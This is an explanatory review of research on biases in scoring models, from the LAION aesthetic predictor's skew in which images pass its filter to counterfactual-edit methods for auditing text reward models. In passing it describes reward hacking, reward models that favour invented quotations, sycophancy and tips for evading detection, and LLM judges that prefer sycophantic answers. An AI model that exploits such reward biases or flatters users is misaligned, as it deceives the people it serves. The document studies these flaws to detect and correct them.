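The predictor doesn't work on pixels directly. CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and texts in one vector space, first turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The predictor then computes a weighted sum of those numbers:

score = w · e(image) + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that scores come close to people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked an image. CLIP embeddings represent both what an image shows and how it looks, so the weights can raise an image's score for its subject as easily as for good lighting.

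*LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) reports that some more complex networks predicted the ratings slightly better than the linear model. Schuhmann, LAION's founder, still chose the linear model for release because its rankings of web images looked best to him when he inspected them.

These scores are meant to be comparable across all images, unlike scores learned from preference pairs, because a picture that people rate 7 should score about 7 whatever it shows. So LAION could apply a single cutoff to all 2.37 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B, its collection of images from the web.

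| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on the images scoring at least 5. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers widely use the much smaller set scoring at least 6.5 to fine-tune generators and build further datasets.

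A higher cutoff magnifies the effect of small differences in score. Suppose that scores were normally distributed and that one kind of image averaged 0.2 standard deviations above the rest. Images of that kind would be about 1.3 times as likely as others to pass a cutoff of 5, and twice as likely to pass a cutoff of 6.5.

### What scored high and low

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three datasets: the 1.2 billion web images that scored at least 4.5, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern art. They mainly compared images above and below a score of 6.5.

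They also looked at up to five random images from each half-point band of scores in each dataset, 97 in all. Of the 27 images that scored at least 6.5, 11 showed landscapes or nature, 9 showed cityscapes and 7 showed people. Of the 30 that scored from 5.5 to 6.5, 20 showed people. Of the 40 that scored below 5.5, 20 showed inanimate objects and 7 were abstract.

These pictures suggest that the predictor rates realistic scenes higher than objects and abstraction, and the WikiArt counts support this. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of WikiArt but 73% of its images scoring at least 6.5. About 6% of Realist works reached that score, compared with 0.5% of Cubist works, one of 762 Picassos and none of the 2,782 Abstract Expressionist works.

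The counts also show how a few similar pictures can fill the top of a ranking. Cityscapes passed 6.5 far more often than landscapes (11.7% against 3.8%). But two French painters of street scenes, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, have 384 pictures on the site, and 376 of them scored high. If WikiArt classes all of these as cityscapes, the other cityscapes passed only 3.9% of the time, about as often as landscapes. An auditor reading from the top of the list could easily mistake high scores for two painters' work for a general preference for cities.

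The predictor also rewards things other than "realism". *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) found that it gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots in a sample that also included photographs and black-and-white pictures. The report chose the sample to show the flaws of existing scorers in a comparison with its own, so the sample doesn't establish how common the problem is. Ranking museum collections could not have revealed the preference for anime, because they contain hardly any.

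### Which captions passed the filter

For the web images, Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that refer to groups of people. They measured whether each word became more or less common above the cutoff, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log(share of captions with the word, images scoring at least 6.5 / share of captions with the word, whole dataset)

A PMI of zero means the cutoff keeps images with that word at the average rate. "Woman" or "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity terms and the most captions above the cutoff, 15,706. Images with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to fall below the cutoff. The 6.5 set contains 102 captions with "gay" or "gays", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender", 2 with "bisexual" and none with "nonbinary". Images with captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often than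 average, and those with captions mentioning Jews or Muslims passed less often.

The terms for "white" and "Latino" both had a PMI of −0.95, so they appeared above the cutoff about 40% to 50% as often as chance would predict, depending on the base of the logarithm. The figure for "Latino" is less reliable because it is based on only 26 captions, compared with 9,617 for "white". The search for "white" would also match white horses and black-and-white photographs, so the result is weak evidence about images of white people. Terms for Asian and African people passed the cutoff more often than terms for Europeans, perhaps because, as Taylor and colleagues suggest, captions rarely mention that someone is white.

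The difference between women and men is much better supported, because it comes from a count over more than a billion captions. It was not visible in the sampled pictures. Only about 2.5% of captions in the 6.5 set mention women, so the ten high-scoring web images the team looked at would usually include none.

The counts still support only a narrow conclusion. They describe captions, and many pictures of women have captions that don't mention women. They also compare the 6.5 set with images that had already scored at least 4.5, so they don't measure what the lower cutoff removed. Stable Diffusion's first version used a cutoff of 5, so its training images may have been much less skewed than the 6.5 set.

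### The type of image or the people in it

The predictor could produce this gap without responding to gender. Captions that mention women may more often accompany posed portraits and art prints, while those that mention men may more often accompany news or product photographs. The cutoff does favor certain sources. The 25 most common websites supply 36% of the whole web dataset and about 52% of the 6.5 set. Sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, are more prominent in the 6.5 set.

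Taylor and colleagues did not compare pictures of women and men within one type of image, so their audit doesn't rule this explanation out. The filter changes who appears in the training data either way, but the cause matters to a developer who wants to correct the imbalance. Balancing portraits against product photographs would do little if the predictor responds to gender itself.

The museum data allow a rougher version of the missing comparison, because several departments hold mostly three-dimensional objects.

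| Met department | Median score | Images scoring at least 6 |
|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 483 of 2,289 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 1,240 of 30,597 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 12 of 37,709 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas, and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 of 6,191 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 15 of 13,054 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 7 of 30,011 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favors western and Japanese art, which they call an imperial gaze. No African, Oceanian, Egyptian or Islamic work scored 6.5 or more. They acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may partly explain this, and the table suggests that it explains a great deal. European sculpture has almost the same median as the African, American and Oceanian collection. At the rate for European sculpture, only about two of that collection's 6,191 images would have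 scored 6 or more, so finding none is unsurprising. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the western tradition, has the lowest median of any department. The predictor might still have a cultural preference among paintings, but testing for it would require comparing paintings from different cultures.

The team also describes the skew toward women as a male gaze, referring to the idea in art criticism that western artists painted women to please male viewers. But only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings from WikiArt scored at least 6.5, which fits this description poorly because such paintings usually depict women.

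Editing one feature of a picture can separate the two explanations better, and two studies that did this included the predictor. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found that its scores rose with blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows and fell with a mustache. They saw no clear pattern in these results, but most of them favor features more common in pictures of women, which gives the gender explanation some support. Skin tone seems to matter less. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 210 real photographs, and the predictor's average score fell in both cases. It fell by a similar amount when Xu made the same change to everything except the skin, which suggests that the predictor penalizes altered pictures.

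### How people produced the ratings

To find out why the predictor rates some images higher than others, Taylor and colleagues reconstructed its development from public material, including code, dataset pages and an unlisted video by Schuhmann that they found through LAION's chat server. The training data had three sources.

| Source | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
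| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of a photography contest website | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

About 60% of the images were photographs from one English-language website, and the team offers this as an explanation for why realistic pictures score highly. The raters were probably mostly western, and in the second dataset the 50 most active people supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Schuhmann weighted the three datasets according to his own taste.

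The contest ratings also share a common scale only within each contest, because members voted on how good a photograph was for a given theme, such as skyscapes. The researchers who collected AVA found that contests on negative themes, such as fear, tended to receive lower votes. A predictor trained on these votes may therefore give a frightening picture a low score because of its theme, even if the picture is good. This is a version of the offset problem in preference pairs, with contests in place of prompts, except that here the model learns the offsets as if they were differences in quality.

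This history makes the audit's findings plausible but doesn't show how much each source contributed. It also doesn't directly explain why images with captions mentioning women passed more often than those with captions mentioning men. The contest voters may have preferred pictures of women, or CLIP's embeddings may have linked such pictures to features the voters liked. Retraining the predictor without one of the three datasets would help distinguish these possibilities.

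### Effects on generated images

A filter affects a generator only through its training data, but a score can also guide the generation of each image directly. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this more direct use in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They used the LAION predictor and five models that also take the prompt into account. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS learned from human preferences between images, while CLIP and VQAScore measure how well an image matches its description.

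The generators they used turn random noise into a picture. A method called ReNO keeps the generator fixed and adjusts the noise step by step to raise the score:

best noise = the noise z that maximizes R(G(z, prompt), prompt)

In the first experiment, the prompts asked for full-body photos of women or men, often in ordinary situations such as eating a pizza. An automatic classifier then flagged images with sexual content. Optimizing for the scoring model PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Optimizing for the LAION predictor produced a similar gender gap with one of the three generators, SD-Turbo.

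The second experiment used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender. The team first searched for noise that made the generator draw a subject such as a Black female doctor, then raised the score from that starting point. The subject changed from non-White to White in 89.2% of images for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. When the team lowered the score instead, the subjects mostly stayed non-White, so the direction of optimization mattered, beyond any pull from the neutral prompt toward the generator's default person. The exact percentages are less certain, because the team used CLIP embeddings to classify race and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP.

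Finally, they scored existing sets of matched images whose subjects differed mainly in race and gender. This part covered only the five models that use prompts. For each prompt they fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. For occupations, scores tended to favor the gender that holds most of those jobs in US labor statistics. Some of the matched images also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, but the comparison still controls for the type of image far better than a caption count does, so it is stronger evidence that the people depicted can affect a score.

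Other models therefore also show demographic bias, but they do not consistently share the LAION predictor's skew toward women. Optimizing for ImageReward changed more than 39% of the images classified as female to male. When Mannering and colleagues used the same optimization method with a version of HPS on 300 generated faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male.

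## Changing one attribute at a time with counterfactual pairs

The caption counts for the LAION predictor couldn't show whether it responds to gender or to the kind of picture women tend to appear in. Every list of extreme-scoring examples has this limit, because the attributes that correlate with high scores also correlate with one another. If the friendly answers in a dataset also tend to be longer and better spelled, they may fill the top of the ranking even for a reward model that ignores tone.

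Counterfactual pairs are meant to avoid this problem by having the two versions differ only in the attribute being tested. In practice, edits usually change other attributes too, and researchers have put much of their effort into correcting for those changes.

### The average effect of an attribute

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, contrast two ways of measuring how much an attribute matters to a reward model. The simple way compares different responses:

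naive difference = average score of responses with the attribute − average score of responses without it

The causal way compares two versions of the same response:

average effect = average of [r(x, y with the attribute) − r(x, y without the attribute)]

Suppose the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones. The naive difference then counts the penalty for typos as a reward for positive sentiment, and collecting more reviews doesn't correct this. The average effect excludes that penalty because both versions of each review have the same typos. It also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which is the same for both versions.

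An auditor can average an attribute's effect on reward over all responses, over those that have the attribute, or over those that lack it. Reber and colleagues found that these averages can differ substantially. The last is probably the most relevant to reward hacking, because it estimates how much reward a policy would gain by adding the attribute.

### Edits that flip a preference

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses edits to explain a reward model's individual decisions. The researchers start with two responses to one prompt and call the higher-scoring one chosen and the other rejected. GPT-4o picks out the words in each response that bear on each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity, verbosity and neutrality. It then rewrites each response once per attribute, keeping its changes close to those words, which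 yields 30 edited responses per comparison. The edits are meant to make the chosen response worse and the rejected response better.

The reward model scores each edited response, and the team compares that score with the score of the other original response. An edit that reverses the preference is a counterfactual, and one that preserves it is a semifactual. Suppose a chosen answer about exam preparation scores 3 and the rejected answer scores 1. If a vaguer version of the chosen answer scores 2, the edit is a semifactual. If a version that encourages cheating scores 0, the edit is a counterfactual. Harmlessness then appears to matter more to this decision than detail does.

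An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute flips the reward model's preference. The 15 flip rates form a profile of the model. The team profiled three small models from the OpenAssistant project, using up to 500 comparisons from each of three preference datasets. Two models, v1 and v2, share an architecture and differ only in their training data. The third, Pythia, is larger.

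The harmlessness dataset provided a check on the method, because only v2 had trained on it. On that dataset, v2's preference flipped most often when edits made the chosen response more harmful, more willing to answer, less careful with private information or less neutral. Its profile had rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of only 0.16 and 0.10 with those of the other two models, whose profiles had a correlation of 0.68 with each other.

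The edits can also reveal differences between models that prefer the same response. In one comparison, v1 and v2 both preferred a response that withheld someone's phone number over one that tried to identify the number's owner. But v1's preference flipped after edits to the response's manner, such as politeness and assertiveness. For v2, only two of the five edits that lowered the score most flipped the preference, and those changed sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2's preference had the more trustworthy basis, a difference that the two original scores could not show.

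Single comparisons can mislead, however. The team examined the comparison whose edits best matched v2's overall profile, a question about betting on dog fights. Adding "the hell" to the polite refusal raised its score from both v2 and OffsetBias, a stronger model with 8 billion parameters. The team then collected 110 harmlessness comparisons in which GPT-4o had inserted the phrase. The rude version scored higher in 75% of them for Pythia, 56% for v2, 51% for v1, 30% for OffsetBias and 15% for a Skywork model. If the phrase had no consistent effect on a model's scores, the rate would be near 50%, and with 110 pairs anything from about 41% to 59% could be chance. Only Pythia clearly tended to score the rude version higher, while OffsetBias usually scored it lower, despite the dog-fight result.

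Flip rates are also hard to interpret as measures of an attribute's effect. A flip depends on both the gap between the two original scores and how much the edit changed one of them. The profile from worsening chosen responses had little in common with the profile from improving rejected ones, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.49. GPT-4o's instructions were also to make the edited response better or worse than its competitor, not just to change one attribute, so an edit labelled "clarity" may have changed overall quality.

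For comparison, GPT-4o also made 15 random changes to each response, without targeting any attribute. For chosen responses, at least one random change flipped the preference in 64%, 84% and 86% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 76%, 81% and 83% for the targeted edits. Targeting made a large difference only for rejected responses, which random changes seldom improve. A flip caused by damaging a good response is therefore weak evidence about the attribute the edit targeted.

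### Scores that change with any rewording

Rewording a text can change the score a reward model gives it, even when its meaning stays the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased the prompts and responses in a standard benchmark and measured how often a reward model still scored the better response higher. Its accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on ordinary chat and by about 12 on safety questions. An auditor who edits a response to change one attribute could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for the effect of the attribute.

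Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how serious this mistake can be. They studied language models that answer questions, but the same logic applies to reward models. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the gender of patients in medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence. They also repeated an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style, but compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of those concerned gender.

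Their results also support measuring average score differences rather than counting flips. In a separate experiment, two language models classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. In the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. Flip counts miss a small, consistent shift like this and include random changes in both directions. A signed average captures the shift, and the random changes tend to cancel across many pairs.

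Averaging doesn't remove side effects that always push the score the same way. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, splits the difference within an edited pair into four parts: the intended change, accidental changes to what the judge is supposed to measure, other unintended changes, and noise. Only the noise averages out on its own. For example, if the language model that makes the edits always corrects spelling, every edited response benefits from better spelling.

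### Rewriting a response twice

The solution in *RATE* is to rewrite the response a second time. A language model first rewrites the response to remove the attribute, then rewrites that version to put the attribute back. The auditor compares the two rewrites and leaves the original out. Here is an invented example:

| Version | Attribute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Present | 5.0 |
| First rewrite | Removed | 4.2 |
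| Second rewrite | Restored | 4.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.8. But the original also scores 0.4 higher than the second rewrite, even though both have the attribute. That gap comes from the rewriting itself, which may have flattened the style or dropped a detail. Both rewrites went through the same process, so the difference between them, 4.6 − 4.2 = 0.4, is a better estimate of the attribute's effect.

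The method depends on two assumptions. The side changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, so that the rewriter is as likely to fix a typo when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. Their effect on the score must also add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. Under these assumptions,

score = A(attribute, unchanged features) + B(side changes)

and the difference between the two rewrites is

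A(present) − A(absent) + B(second rewrite) − B(first rewrite)

The two B terms have the same average, so they cancel over many responses, though not necessarily for any single response. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these assumptions, which they describe as sufficient conditions that show the approach can work.

One test of the method measured how much beginning with a vowel changes a film review's score from a reward model called FsfairX. The true effect should be zero, so any other estimate is an error. Typos were then added only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel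 lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the dataset, adding more typos increased the error both in the single-rewrite estimate and in a simple comparison of reviews that began with a vowel and reviews that didn't. The estimate from comparing two rewrites stayed near zero.

A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be small. The data was varied so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. As this likelihood rose, the naive difference changed a great deal, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly negative, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed steady.

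On three real reward models, FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM, the naive difference gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models toward long answers may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. OffsetBias's developers designed it to correct several biases in FsfairX, including the one toward length. The double rewrite showed less improvement on length than the naive difference did.

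Some scores printed in the paper show how this happens. They cover eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of long-form explanations. GPT-4o made each answer longer or shorter, then rewrote the result to reverse the change. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by an average of 0.019, where these answers score between about 0.08 and 0.17. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer version scores higher only five times, and the average difference is 0.002. Nearly all of the apparent effect of length disappears in the second comparison, though eight answers are too few to settle the question.

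The assumptions can fail when the rewriter makes different unintended changes in each direction. For example, it may add a new fact when asked for a longer answer and cut an existing one when asked for a shorter answer. Some attributes also make no sense for some responses. When the team asked for positive and then negative versions of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewriter produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The score of such a sentence reveals little about sentiment, so the team recommends reading a sample of the rewrites before trusting the average.

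### Comparing edited pairs with human judgment

An average effect does not show whether a reward model's preference is a flaw, because people may prefer the attribute just as strongly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore collected human judgments on edited pairs. They used double rewriting to vary five attributes: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each attribute, they built pairs for 100 questions, and three people judged every pair.

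The team tested four reward models, including GRM-Gemma-2B and GRM-Llama-3B, and reported two rates. Skew is how often a model prefers the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration, which averaged 39.4%, is how often a model's choice differs from that of the majority of the three raters.

The individual biases differ widely from that average. The models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, the largest skew of the five, but people preferred it about as often, and the disagreement rate was only 12.6%. The models chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, close to an even split, while people preferred it only 20.9% of the time, and the disagreement rate was above 50%. Choosing the jargon-heavy version at random 47.5% of the time would have produced a disagreement rate of about 49%, so the models' choices on these pairs were no better than random.

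The result for length seems to conflict with the finding in *RATE* that length matters little. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. Part of the explanation may be that skew counts wins regardless of size, so a model that always scores the longer answer slightly higher has a skew of 100%. A model whose scores don't depend on length would have a skew near 50%, and it would still disagree with people who dislike padding. Much of this "length bias" could be a failure to penalize text that adds nothing.

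The human labels are less reliable for some attributes than for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three raters choosing at random between the two responses would average 75%. The actual raters reached 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so the majority label on any one of these pairs means little, although occasional votes for a tie could also have lowered the rate. The overall gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is more reliable than the disagreement rate, because errors on individual pairs partly average out.

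Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, and the disagreement between models and people was among the largest. But the researchers rated this attribute themselves, because the questions required knowledge of language technology. The edits may also have changed more than vagueness. In the paper's printed example, the specific answer is in continuous prose and the vague one uses a series of labelled headings. Since reward models strongly favor structure, some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for headings. Double rewriting wouldn't correct this, because the rewriter adds headings when it makes an answer vaguer and removes them when it makes one more specific.

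The pairs for structure raise a smaller doubt, because the appendix prints exactly the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the team used that instruction, those pairs did not isolate structure.

The same team asked three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to compare pairs of responses directly. These LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models favored it slightly less often than people did. An auditor who used one of these judges in place of human raters could have concluded that the reward models scored sycophantic responses too low.

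The team checked whether the models' preferences could have come from training data by examining 2,500 of the preference pairs used to train all four reward models. Raters had chosen the structured response in 65.5% of pairs where only one response was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one had jargon. That slight preference for jargon might have taught the models to rate it more highly than people do. The team then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per attribute, after adding more of that attribute to the rejected response in each pair. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. Changes for the other three attributes were small enough to be due to chance, and disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy.

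This improvement is only partial evidence that the diagnosis was right. The new training pairs came from the same kind of GPT-4o rewrite as the test pairs, so the models may have learned to recognize that style of editing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also warns that correcting one bias at a time can push a policy toward exploiting correlated biases.

### Training a model to propose explanations

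All of these methods need someone to name the attributes first, but researchers have begun to automate the search for attributes to test. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose explanations for a particular reward model's choices and used edits to check them. Given a prompt and two scored responses, the language model writes short statements such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

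Training has two stages. The explainer first learns from examples written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 new response pairs, and another language model tests each explanation with two edits. One edit adds the behavior the explanation describes to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and the other removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples for the second stage, and the others become the rejected ones.

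For the evaluation, the explainer generated three explanations for each of 300 new response pairs. The following results are for FsfairX, with an explainer built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Source of explanations | Passed the add test | Passed the remove test | Passed both | Matched the original preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations (the 15 attributes) | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% | 74.47% |
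| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% | 74.56% |
| RewardExplainer, first stage only | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% | 73.56% |
| RewardExplainer, both stages | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% | 91.56% |

For the last column, an LLM judge read the prompt, both responses and the explanation, then chose which response should score higher if the explanation were the only criterion. With RewardExplainer's explanations, the judge picked the higher-scoring response 91.56% of the time, but only 48.44% of the explanations passed both edits. Most of the explanations therefore described a real difference between the responses, but about half failed to show that this difference affected the score in both directions. This gap between correlation and cause was measured on a single reward model.

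The explainer did slightly worse than GPT-4o before the second stage, so that stage accounts for its whole advantage. The advantage also held for two other reward models. The best version of the explainer passed both tests 41.43% of the time for one model and 45.32% for the other, against 35.00% and 38.11% for GPT-4o. The comparison isn't quite even, because RewardExplainer had trained on the results of these same tests and GPT-4o had not.

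### What failures and passes mean for an auditor

The percentages for FsfairX are based on 900 explanations, of which 436 passed both tests, 152 passed only the add test, 91 passed only the remove test and 221 passed neither. The simplest reason for a failure is that the explanation was wrong, but a clumsy edit may also have had side effects that outweighed a real preference. A preference can also work in only one direction. For example, adding a numbered list to plain prose may raise the score, while removing one of several lists may change nothing.

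Some explanations may have failed before any editing. The procedure first screens out explanations that don't distinguish the two responses, and these probably count as failures because the totals equal the number of explanations the system wrote. An auditor should therefore treat a failed explanation as unresolved and read any edits before discarding it, especially if it passed one of the two tests.

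Passing is not proof either, because any score change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small, and the test doesn't compare it with the change a paraphrase would cause. If an edit moved the score up or down at random, it would pass each test half the time and both about a quarter of the time.

An edit can also pass the test because it changed something other than the attribute being tested. One of the paper's examples concerns the question "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scoring answer was muddled, mentioning "wings or the ability to fly" before denying that cattle can fly. To test whether directness raises the score, the editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But that edit also made the answer clearer and more accurate. The remove test is better evidence here because it started with a response that was already accurate. The editor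 moved the correct statement later in that response, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. An auditor who took the first change in score as the effect of directness would get an estimate about twice as large.

The size of an effect is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of something that should matter. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) makes this comparison for computer code. In one reward model, the effect of formatting was 1.24, while the margin for correct code was 0.04. The model scored buggy code with comments higher than correct code without them 98.6% of the time. The paper also found a bias involving comments that reversed direction in a larger model from the same family, so an auditor can't assume that a result for one reward model holds for its successor.

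He and colleagues also used their explainer to look for flaws. They kept explanations that passed both tests in cases where the reward model disagreed with human raters. For a model called RM-Mistral-7B, they grouped these explanations into six suspected biases, including preferences for padding, for firmer wording such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect", and for precise statements of uncertainty. People may well want such precision when the numbers have a basis. The tests can show that a reward model responds to these statements, but a person still has to judge whether that response is a flaw.

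The team then trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response showed one of these biases. Its score on a benchmark of reward-hacking examples rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained came from targeting the biases.

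## Finding unknown biases in Skywork-V2 from its high-scoring responses

He and colleagues trained their explainer to account for individual choices, then looked for flaws among its explanations. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, presented at ICML, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for flaws from the start, using a method that takes its first ideas from high-scoring responses. They tried it on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2 from here on), a Bradley-Terry reward model that was then first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Its developer had trained the series on 26 million curated preference pairs, so any remaining flaws persisted despite careful data selection.

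The search needs a definition of bias that a program can apply. Wang and colleagues count an attribute A as a bias if the reward model scores responses higher when they have it, while another language model, acting as judge, prefers them without it:

R(A) = average effect of A on the reward model's score

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A

A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

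The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is there to separate flaws from sensible preferences, such as one for accuracy.

### How the search works

The team wrote short descriptions of 20 topics, such as Python debugging, news events that never happened and users seeking agreement with a conspiracy theory, and generated prompts for each. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2 scored the answers.

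Next, a language model read several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposed attributes that were more common at one end of the ranking. The responses all came from one prompt because scores for different prompts have no common zero point. The team also reversed the scores, so that the responses Skywork-V2 rated highest looked like the worst. This encouraged the language model to name faults it might otherwise have overlooked.

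The team started with 64 proposed attributes per topic and tested each on pairs of responses. GPT-5 mini rewrote responses to include the attribute, Skywork-V2 scored the original and the rewrite, and the judge chose between them. To save money, the team used the original as the version without the attribute, which is reasonable when few originals have it.

After each round, the search dropped at most 40% of the attributes for a low R and at most 30% for a high J. It kept 16 of the rest, favoring those that no other attribute beat on both measures. The language model, given the earlier results, then proposed four variations on each of the 16, and the originals and variations competed in the next round. Ten attributes remained after five rounds.

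The team then tested these attributes on prompts kept out of the search, using two more rewriters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. It kept the attributes that met both conditions with statistical significance after correcting for the number of candidates. It then removed duplicates and any attributes that people would not consider undesirable, and ran a final test of the rest on another unseen set of prompts.

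### Ten confirmed biases

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In the final test, 10 of the candidates were significant for both the reward model and the judge. Each cell lists the figures for rewrites by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

| Prompt topic | Attribute | Change in score | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | A quotation from a named official, without a source | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
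| The model's consciousness | Technical terms explained in parentheses | +2.16, +1.47, +1.54 | 36%, 39%, 26% |
| The model's consciousness | A claim to learn continuously | +0.84, +0.95, +0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% |
| Political opinions | An opening claim to be objective and unbiased | +1.16, +1.33, +1.32 | 36%, 41%, 40% |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
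| Conspiracy beliefs | Praise for vigilance as responsible skepticism | +0.24, +1.05, +0.39 | 22%, 36%, 9% |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Encouragement to gather evidence | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% |
| Unethical requests | A checklist for reporting the behavior | +2.07, +1.77, +0.58 | 12%, 33%, 16% |
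| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that get people caught | +1.87, +1.57, +0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% |

Some of these are plainly flaws. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected a poll, and the original response declines to answer. The rewritten version adds a denial from an invented editor-in-chief named Jane Doe. In another, the response refuses to help someone sneak into a concert, then lists the behavior that tends to give people away. The mental health advice is more debatable. It could seem patronizing to a user who asked about contrails, but many people would consider it harmless.

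Two of the ten biases have weaker support because only one rewriter's responses passed both the score test and the judge test. Each test required two of the three rewriters, but not the same two. When responses encouraged users to gather evidence, Skywork-V2 gave higher scores to the rewrites by GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, while the judge objected to those by GPT-5 mini and Grok, so only GPT-5 mini's rewrites passed both tests. The same was true of responses that described the mistakes that get people caught.

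Four of the seven failed candidates did not raise the score reliably, and in all four the gain was largest when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting. For example, long bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas raised the score by 6.37 points in its rewrites but by only 0.27 and 0.99 in the other two models' rewrites. Adding those two models exposed a selection effect. The search had used only GPT-5 mini as a rewriter, so it favored attributes that happened to raise the score when that model made the edits, much as the top of a ranking collects large errors.

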